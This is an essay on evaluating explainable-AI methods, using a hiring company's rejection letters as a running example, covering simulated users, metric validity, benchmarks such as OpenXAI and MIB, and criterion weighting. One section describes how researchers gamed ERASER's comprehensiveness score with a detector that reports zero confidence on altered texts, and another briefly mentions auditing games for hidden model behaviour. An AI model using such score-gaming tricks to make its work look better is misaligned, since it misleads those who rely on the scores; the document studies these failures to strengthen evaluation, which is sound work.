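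### Imitating particular groups

The hiring company wants to know what applicants, managers, auditors and developers each need, so a substitute has to reproduce the differences between them. In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4 gave lower ratings for simplicity when playing an end user than when playing a developer, as one might expect. But the researchers averaged the ratings across the four roles before comparing them with people's, and didn't recruit the 48 people by role. Nobody yet knows whether GPT-5.4's ratings as a manager resemble a real manager's.

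Evidence from opinion surveys is discouraging. *SimBench* (2025) found that language models imitated specific demographic groups less well than the general population, and that how much worse they did depended on the kind of group. This is probably close to a worst case, since the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that a model's internals contained information about how groups' opinions differ, but that the model barely used it. Changing the identity in the prompt shifted the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, and the shift was not towards the new group's real views.

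Tests of AI assistants with simulated users have similar problems. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that such tests hide differences between demographic groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) cites research in which models agreed with White annotators more than with Black or Asian annotators on subjective questions such as politeness. A company that used such a model to check the tone of its letters might not learn that some applicants found them rude.

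### Rejecting bad explanations early

Most researchers who build these substitutes want to reject bad explanations before running experiments with people, not to replace those experiments. *ConSim* (2025), which has language models predict a classifier's output from explanations, describes its results as an approximation that can justify a study with people. Screening can also make such a study smaller. In the first task of Chen and colleagues, a researcher who trusted the agent could have reduced the number of participants from 80 to 40 by comparing only LIME with no explanation.

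This works best when it is clear what counts as meeting a requirement. In Sokol and Vogt's two-part approach, for example, a letter with a false counterfactual would fail the technical test even if applicants liked it.

Keeping only the explanations with the highest scores is riskier. If Colin and colleagues had tested only the heatmaps with the best deletion scores, they might have thrown out the most useful ones. The company should use a metric to discard letters that fail a necessary condition, then test the rest on applicants to choose among them.

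### When a substitute could replace people

Before a metric or simulated user can replace people for a given task, it has to predict their results on that task. Testing this requires real members of the user group and the outcome named in the requirement. The test also needs placebo explanations, persuasive but false explanations, and cases where the AI system is wrong, because a substitute that works only on good explanations can't reject bad ones. It needs explanations that weren't used to choose the substitute. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with GPT and Qwen models because these did well in their five experiments, so the suggestion needs testing in new experiments.

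A validation study would also need to test about 29 explanations on people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between a metric and people's results. At $50 per explanation, this would cost about $1,450 with online participants. Few companies could run the same study with hiring managers, although managers are harder to replace with online participants.

A high correlation isn't enough if the company needs the ratings themselves. A judge that rates every letter two points too high correlates perfectly with people but never gives the same rating. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore compares judges with the agreement between people, which was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) dropped one criterion from its official scores, partly because its judges' agreement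 with people on that criterion was only 0.48. People also agreed less with one another on it, which suggests that the criterion needs a better definition before anyone automates the scoring.

Companies don't have to choose between people and simulations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) separates exploratory uses of simulated answers, such as trying out a design, from uses as evidence about people. For the second, researchers need a method that accounts for the differences between simulated and real answers, and the model must not have seen the test material in training. A simple correction is

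estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real − simulated) on the shared cases

Suppose simulated job seekers judge 80% of several thousand cases correctly. On the cases that real job seekers also judged, the simulated ones judge 78% correctly and the real ones 60%. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 62% for real job seekers.

This removes the model's general tendency to do too well, but it reduces the number of participants needed only if simulated answers rise and fall with real ones from case to case. If the two vary equally and have a correlation of 0.65, the company would need about 247 people for each letter instead of 353. At a correlation of 0.5 it would still need 353, and below that the simulated answers would make the estimate less precise.

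The company would have to repeat the comparison after changing the screener, the letters or the language model. A provider can also update a hosted model without the company doing anything, but if the model's weights are downloadable, the company can keep the version it tested.

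## Turning requirements into benchmarks that hold beyond one study

Suppose the company's experiment shows that one kind of rejection letter helps bookkeepers judge whether they have grounds for an appeal. Other employers would like to rely on this result, and researchers would like to turn it into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scores that anyone can use to compare explanation methods. Researchers have to make several choices to get from the experiment to a benchmark score, and a bad choice in any of them can leave applicants with a letter that scores well but doesn't help them.

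| Stage | For the rejection letter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Applicants can judge whether they have grounds for an appeal. | Applicants may have wanted something else, such as a person to talk to. |
| Criterion | The letter is complete. | Researchers use "complete" for different properties. |
| Measure | The share of the screener's inputs that the letter mentions | A letter can mention the employment gap without saying that the screener took it for unemployment. |
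| Sample | 500 rejected bookkeepers at one company | Nurses, managers or another screener may give different results. |
| Total score | Completeness and compactness, added together | The weights can decide which letter wins. |
| Publication | Vendors compete for the top score. | Vendors may find ways to raise the score that don't help applicants. |

### One name, several properties

Speith counted nearly 250 properties in 160 publications, which shows how unstable the names are. Even a single definition can cover two properties. The survey by Liao and colleagues defined an explanation as complete if it covered everything the AI uses, or if it helped people understand many of the AI's recommendations. A letter that lists all twelve inputs behind one decision covers everything but may reveal little about how the screener treats other people. A letter that gives only the rule "we reject anyone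 with a gap of over a year" leaves out the other inputs but reveals how the screener treats many other people. Two benchmarks for completeness could therefore rank these letters in opposite orders.

Speith also wants researchers to specify whether people should understand the explanation, the output or the model. The bookkeeper may understand every word of her letter and know what "fail" means, but have no idea how the screener would treat a different CV.

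The review *Unifying VXAI* found more than 400 explanation metrics in 362 sources, many of them minor variants of one another, and sorted them into 41 groups. It excluded four others because they were conceptually flawed or didn't match any desired property. But metrics with the same name can give different results. To test the faithfulness of a heatmap, researchers may scramble the model and see whether the heatmap changes, alter the highlighted inputs, or retrain the model without those inputs. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a benchmark score for "faithfulness" means little unless the benchmark's makers say which test they used.

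### Does the measure capture the property?

A measure has construct validity if it captures the property it is supposed to capture. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence for this:

- **Content:** the test covers the whole property, and not only the part that is easy to measure.
- **Criterion:** the score goes up and down with some outside result, such as the share of applicants who judge their grounds for an appeal correctly.
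- **Convergent and discriminant:** the score correlates with measures of related properties and doesn't correlate with measures of unrelated ones.

Deletion scores and similar formal metrics have mostly failed to predict how well people do with an explanation. Researchers also tend to start with the test and define the property later. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes an approach from social science that reverses this order. Researchers first turn a vague idea into a precise concept, then design an instrument to measure it, and finally check the measurements against the concept. For example, "understandable" might become "after one reading, the applicant can name the input that counted most against her and say how the screener interpreted it".

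Questionnaires can fail too, even when they look reliable. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake reviews, measured six aspects of explanation quality, including satisfaction, decision support and cognitive load. People's answers to the questions on each aspect were consistent with one another, but the aspects were so closely related that the data couldn't separate them.

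To check whether its questionnaires measured different things, the study relied partly on a ratio of the correlations between questionnaires to the correlations within them. Suppose any two satisfaction questions correlate at 0.7, as do any two decision-support questions, and a satisfaction question correlates with a decision-support question at 0.65. The ratio is then 0.65 / 0.7 = 0.93, above the usual limit of 0.85 to 0.90. Many of the study's ratios exceeded this limit. People may have liked or disliked an explanation overall and answered every question accordingly. A benchmark that reported all six scores could therefore be reporting largely redundant results.

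### Whose requirements do existing benchmarks test?

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for attribution methods, with public leaderboards. It compares six methods and a random baseline on one synthetic dataset and seven real ones, on topics such as loans, reoffending and heart disease. It uses eleven metrics to measure faithfulness and stability, without human participants.

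The table gives some results for logistic regression, a simple model that assigns each feature a fixed weight. Feature agreement is the share of the most important features that a method identifies correctly, and rank agreement also requires them to be in the right order. The prediction gap is how much the model's output changes when the tester alters the features that a method ranks highest. Instability, shown on a logarithmic scale, is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The instability figures come from a credit risk dataset and the others from an income dataset.

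| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Prediction gap | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.124 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.124 | 8.87 |
| LIME | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.126 | 9.59 |
| SHAP | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 10.01 |
| Random | 0.188 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 12.84 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the metric. LIME has the largest prediction gap but lower agreement than the gradient methods. SHAP does better than chance at picking the right features but worse than chance at putting them in order.

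Gradient methods recover the model's weights, and their nearly perfect scores imply that the benchmark treats those weights as the correct answer. SHAP probably does badly here because it roughly multiplies each weight by the difference between the person's value and the average.

The difference matters to the bookkeeper. The invented screener from the deletion test gave 5 points for each typing error, 2 for each month of employment gap and 1 for each thousand dollars of requested salary. An explanation that matches these weights puts the typing errors first. But compared with the average applicant, the bookkeeper got 28 extra points for her gap and only 5 for her errors. A developer may want the weights, while she needs to hear about the gap. (The weights also depend on the units. If the company counted the gap in years, its weight would be 24.)

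Agarwal and colleagues introduce their benchmark by describing doctors and judges who have to decide when to rely on a model, but none of the metrics tests whether an explanation helps with that decision. The benchmark does address a concern of people assessed by a model, by comparing the explanations' scores for men and women. In this comparison, SHAP's explanations on the income data were less faithful for one group than for the other.

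Synthetic data let researchers decide in advance which features matter, but a model trained on the data may not use those features. If features A and B determine the outcome, and C and D correlate with them, an accurate model could rely on C and D, and the benchmark would count a faithful explanation of the model as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making all the features independent, but in real CVs, features such as age and years of experience are correlated. The suppressor variables that worry Haufe and colleagues also depend on correlated features, so researchers can't use independent features to test whether a method would lead an auditor to mistake a suppressor for evidence of discrimination.

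Newer benchmarks test methods for explaining what happens inside language models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method can find the circuit, meaning the components and connections, that a model needs for a task. The score combines how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a concept, by changing the concept there and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

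A method does well on MIB if it finds causes precisely and concisely. This suits researchers and developers who want to repair a model, but a method could get a perfect score without producing anything an applicant or a manager could read. The auditing games of Sheshadri and colleagues are closer to what an auditor needs, because success means identifying the hidden behaviour, though the auditor in these games was an AI agent.

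### How the weights decide the winner

A benchmark with several criteria needs a way to combine them if it is to name one winner. Liao and colleagues suggest using ratings like those from their survey as weights. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for compactness, while method B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying each score by the average rating of that criterion and adding the results gives:

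| | Completeness | Compactness | Total for auditing | Total for assessing a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for auditing | 4.28 | 2.84 | | |
| Weight for assessing a system | 3.45 | 3.58 | | |
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.3 | **4.70** | 4.18 |
| Method B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.98 | **4.24** |

A is clearly better for auditing, and B is slightly better for judging what a system can do, so a single leaderboard would rank them wrongly for one of these purposes.

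The narrow win is also an artefact of averaging two groups who disagreed. B wins by 4.49 to 4.11 on the experts' ratings alone, while A wins by 4.26 to 3.97 on the crowdworkers'.

Using ratings as weights is an assumption. Because the survey's scale started at 1, even a criterion that everyone rated "not important" would have a weight of 1. If B scored 0.6 for completeness instead of 0.4, it would win for auditing as well, by 4.84 to 4.70. But with those same scores, if "not important" counted as 0, every weight would fall by one point and A would win by 3.50 to 3.44. We can't determine from the ratings which scale is right.

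Adding scores together also lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. Faithfulness had a weight of 4.66 for auditing. An explanation that scores 0 for faithfulness and 1 for both completeness and compactness gets a total of 7.12, while a perfectly faithful one that scores 0.3 for each of the other two gets only 6.80. The dependency graphs of Zhang and colleagues suggest that some properties depend on others, so it makes more sense to set a minimum for faithfulness and compare only the explanations that reach it.

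### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily a published score can stop meaning anything. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They tested it on ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that highlight words in a text. One of its metrics, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence after the tester removes the highlighted words:

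comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *e*)

Here *f* is the model's confidence in its original answer, *x* is the text and *e* is the set of highlighted words. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the score is 0.3.

Texts with missing words look odd, so a program can learn to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues put such a program in front of the model. It passed ordinary reviews to the model unchanged, but when it recognised a review with the highlighted words removed, it reported zero confidence in the original answer. This raised the score in the example to 0.7. On the film reviews, one explanation method's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that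 LIME scored without the program.

EVAL-X is a pair of metrics meant to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. For example, a program might highlight a full stop whenever the model's answer is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. Simple codes of this kind got the best possible scores on EVAL-X, so the metrics failed to detect them.

These were deliberate attacks, and they don't show that anyone has cheated on a leaderboard. But a vendor could honestly get a milder version of the same result by trying fifty versions of a letter and keeping the one with the highest score. Makers of a rejection-letter benchmark could make this harder by using realistic CVs instead of CVs with blanks, keeping some cases secret, and regularly testing the top-scoring letters on applicants. Hsia and colleagues still see hope for some metrics, and point out that differential privacy, now a standard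 definition of privacy, came after years of other proposals.

### Finding what tasks have in common

A good measure can still give results that don't carry over to other work. For example, the two fraud experiments led to different conclusions with the same three analysts. It would help to know which differences between tasks affect the results.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest finding out from data. Imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and people's performance in each cell. If a few underlying factors determine most of the results, a statistical technique called matrix factorisation can estimate them and predict the empty cells:

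*mᵢⱼ* ≈ *uᵢ* · *vⱼ*

Here *mᵢⱼ* is the result for task *i* with method *j*, *uᵢ* lists how much the task depends on each factor, and *vⱼ* lists how much of each factor the method provides. Suppose counterfactuals improve loan applicants' judgements by 12 points and feature lists improve them by 6. Suppose also that counterfactuals improve job applicants' judgements by 8 points, and nobody has tested feature lists on them. If only one factor matters, feature lists should improve job applicants' judgements by 4 points.

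Filling the table would be expensive, as Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge. Ten tasks and six methods make 60 cells, and at 67 people per cell the researchers would need 4,020 participants, some of them doctors or auditors. The results would still be noisy, because the standard error of the difference between two groups of 67 is about 0.17 standard deviations, nearly twice the average gain Haag found from adding explanations to AI advice.

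An approach that takes fewer resources is to guess which factors affect what a task requires of explanations, then test them one at a time in simplified experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing medical errors at the bedside and moderating social media may have similar requirements, because both involve a quick decision about a single case. Another possible factor is how much of the problem people have left unspecified. Someone may be merely curious about how a self-driving car makes decisions, may want to check a list of dangerous situations, or may want to know in general whether it drives safely in cities. Explanations could also differ in how they express uncertainty and in what their basic units are, how many there are, whether they are structured, and how they combine.

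For example, researchers could give people three or nine reasons why a loan or job application was rejected, and one minute or ten minutes to read them. If nine reasons help only the people with ten minutes, in both lending and hiring, "give no more than three reasons when time is short" could become a requirement for both. This would be more useful than "use SHAP" because it would still apply after someone invents a better method. But a simplified task can mislead researchers, as in the meal experiment, where it failed to show which explanation would help people catch mistakes.

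### Reusable experiments

The 2025 Dagstuhl seminar tried to make experiments easier to repeat. Stumpf and colleagues describe three experimental designs, one for each of these tasks: improving a model that classifies tumours, assessing a hiring system, and deciding which patient gets an intensive care bed.

In the intensive care design, nurses choose which of ten patients to admit, then see an AI's ranking and can change their minds. One group sees the ranking alone, another sees it with counterfactuals, and a third sees it with feature attributions. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers record how often nurses follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Another hospital could keep this structure and replace the patients, the model or the explanations. The design still needs a placebo explanation as a control.

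In the tumour design, each specialist corrects a model's labels for 20 images, three of which are mislabelled. The developers then retrain the model on the corrections and measure whether it improves. This outcome suits developers because it measures the improvement itself, not anyone's opinion of the explanation. The seminar kept the number of errors low so that participants wouldn't lose trust in the model. But with only three errors per specialist, and the same assumptions as for the rejection letters, researchers would need about 141 specialists per group to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught. Testing all five proposed kinds of explanation, plus a group without explanations, would take about 846 specialists.

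No hospital can spare the roughly 840 people needed, which is the best argument for a shared design. Twenty hospitals could each contribute about 42 people and combine the results.

The hiring design relies on a questionnaire and is weaker. The seminar suggested that online participants could play applicants, but expected this to work less well for hiring managers. For auditing in general, it recommended measuring the auditor's actual understanding, the fidelity and stability of explanations, how many cases they cover, and the auditor's trust in the system. Trust seems out of place here because an auditor who finds a serious fault should trust the system less.

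### Reusable questionnaires

A validated scale is a questionnaire whose makers have tested whether its questions measure what they should. Without one, each research team writes its own questions about understanding, and nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the explanations or the wording of the questions.

In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a scale for rating how understandable the features mentioned in an explanation are. For example, an applicant may understand "years of experience" but not "personality score". The researchers drafted questions from earlier research and revised them after interviews with six experts, two small focus groups and a pilot with 89 people. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The researchers used ratings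 from half of the participants to choose the final questions and ratings from the other half to check the result.

The scale has eight questions for numerical features and nine for categorical ones such as type of degree. Some questions cover whether people know what a feature means and how it is measured ("I know what this feature measures"), and the rest cover its relation to the outcome ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome"). Two factors fitted the new data much better than one, so these two groups of questions seem to measure different things, unlike the six questionnaires on fake reviews.

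It is less clear that both of them measure understanding. When a focus group participant suggested asking whether a feature was fair, Rossberg and colleagues decided that fairness was a separate matter, but the final scale still includes the statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". The bookkeeper understands her employment gap and may still think it very unfair to count it against her. A company that left features with low scores out of its letters could therefore hide the reason she would most want to contest. Rossberg and colleagues also warn that filtering features this way would make explanations less true to the model.

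The scale also measures only what people believe they understand. All the participants lived in English-speaking countries, and nobody has tested whether they would give similar answers a month later, or whether a given score means the same for people with different levels of education. The company could still use the first group of questions to find confusing terms before it writes its letters. To check whether applicants have understood a letter, it needs questions with right and wrong answers.

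### Separate results for each purpose

Instead of a single total, a benchmark could report separately how well a method helps applicants prepare an appeal, managers catch mistakes, auditors look for bias and developers fix the model. Each part would measure the outcome that matters for that purpose and set a minimum for faithfulness.

Liao and colleagues suggest how such a part could work for people who make decisions with an AI's help. These users need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, so researchers could ask whether they can tell from the explanation which predictions are uncertain. Asking them to guess the model's output doesn't test this.

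Profiles would have prevented the mistake in the example with methods A and B, because an auditor and a prospective buyer would each look at the column for their own purpose. But someone still has to decide which purposes to include. A vendor can also advertise only its best result, so the benchmark's makers should require every vendor to publish the full profile.

### Should definitions come first?

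Michal Moshkovitz and colleagues argue in *Position*, the 2026 survey of 617 explainability papers, that researchers developed methods before agreeing on what an explanation is, which properties it needs, how to evaluate it and what anyone should do with it. As a result, they argue, researchers can't tell whether the field is making progress. Of the 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and only 11% included a study with users. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers, and its answers matched the team's in 88% of a sample of 25.

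The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, but its 24 mentions covered 16 techniques. About half of the respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. Perhaps people who like explanations were more likely to answer, or the methods are useful in ways nobody has measured.

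Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a universal benchmark because tasks and stakeholders differ too much. They want researchers to treat the usefulness of any property of an explanation as a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who thinks that shorter explanations help managers catch mistakes would first test this with managers. If they do help, length can serve as an inexpensive measure for that task, though it wouldn't fully replace tests with people.

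One objection is that deep learning also had methods long before it had a theory. One reply is that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because researchers could see its predictions improve on shared benchmarks. That is a good answer, but it also suggests that explainability research shouldn't wait for complete agreement before building its own benchmarks.

### The case for a common benchmark

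Srinivas (2026) holds up ImageNet as an example to follow in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account by one of the co-authors. Computer vision researchers agreed that progress on this set of labelled images meant progress in their field. Srinivas hopes that explainability will eventually have a similar challenge, once researchers agree on the field's goals.

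Even an imperfect benchmark can correct mistaken beliefs. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to extract features from a model, but on MIB these features were no better than the model's individual neurons for finding where it represents a concept. A method that learns from labelled examples did best. These results would have been harder to establish if every team had used its own test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) later reported further gains from teams that competed on MIB. For example, they found circuits more reliably by combining several methods and ignoring components whose effects were unstable.

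A common benchmark also makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever metric favours their own method. With its results, a user who would otherwise pick the easiest method to install might at least avoid one that does worse than chance at something they need.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) offers a way to use flawed tests. Psychologists measure personality with many noisy questions and use statistical models to estimate the trait behind the answers. Researchers could similarly treat several benchmarks as imperfect indicators of one ability. This works only if the indicators share a cause, and the completeness and compactness of an explanation probably don't.

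The case for a benchmark is strongest when its purpose is narrow, such as testing whether rejected applicants can tell from a letter that a screener has broken its own rules. Researchers can define success on this task without first settling what an explanation is. They would also learn something useful if a method did well on it and badly everywhere else.

### When does a requirement transfer?

A requirement transfers if explanations that meet it produce the intended result for new people, tasks and systems. Suppose the company finds that letters should say how the screener interpreted a career break. To test whether this holds elsewhere, researchers would state the expected result in advance, then repeat the experiment with the same controls on applicants for other jobs, at other companies, and with screeners that make different kinds of mistakes.

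Finding a significant improvement at two companies would be encouraging but not enough, because the average gain doesn't tell another employer what to expect. The employer also needs to know how much the gain varies between settings. If the true gains average 10 percentage points and follow a bell curve, then:

| Standard deviation of gains between settings | Range that covers 95% of settings | Settings where the letter does harm |
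|---|---|---|
| 4 points | +2 to +18 points | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 8 points | −6 to +26 points | About 1 in 10 |

Another employer could reasonably adopt the requirement without running its own experiment if the spread is 4 points, but if the spread is 8 points, the employer should test the letter first or find out what the harmful settings have in common.

Estimating the spread takes many settings. With only five, an estimated spread of 4 points would be compatible with a true spread of about 2 to 11 points, even if researchers had measured the gain in each setting perfectly. Studying more applicants at the same five companies wouldn't narrow that range.

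The benchmark needs a similar test. Its makers should use it to predict which letters will help applicants most at companies whose data they haven't seen, and then run the experiment there. If the highest-scoring letters don't help those applicants more than the others do, the company shouldn't choose a letter by its score, even if the requirement behind the score is sound.
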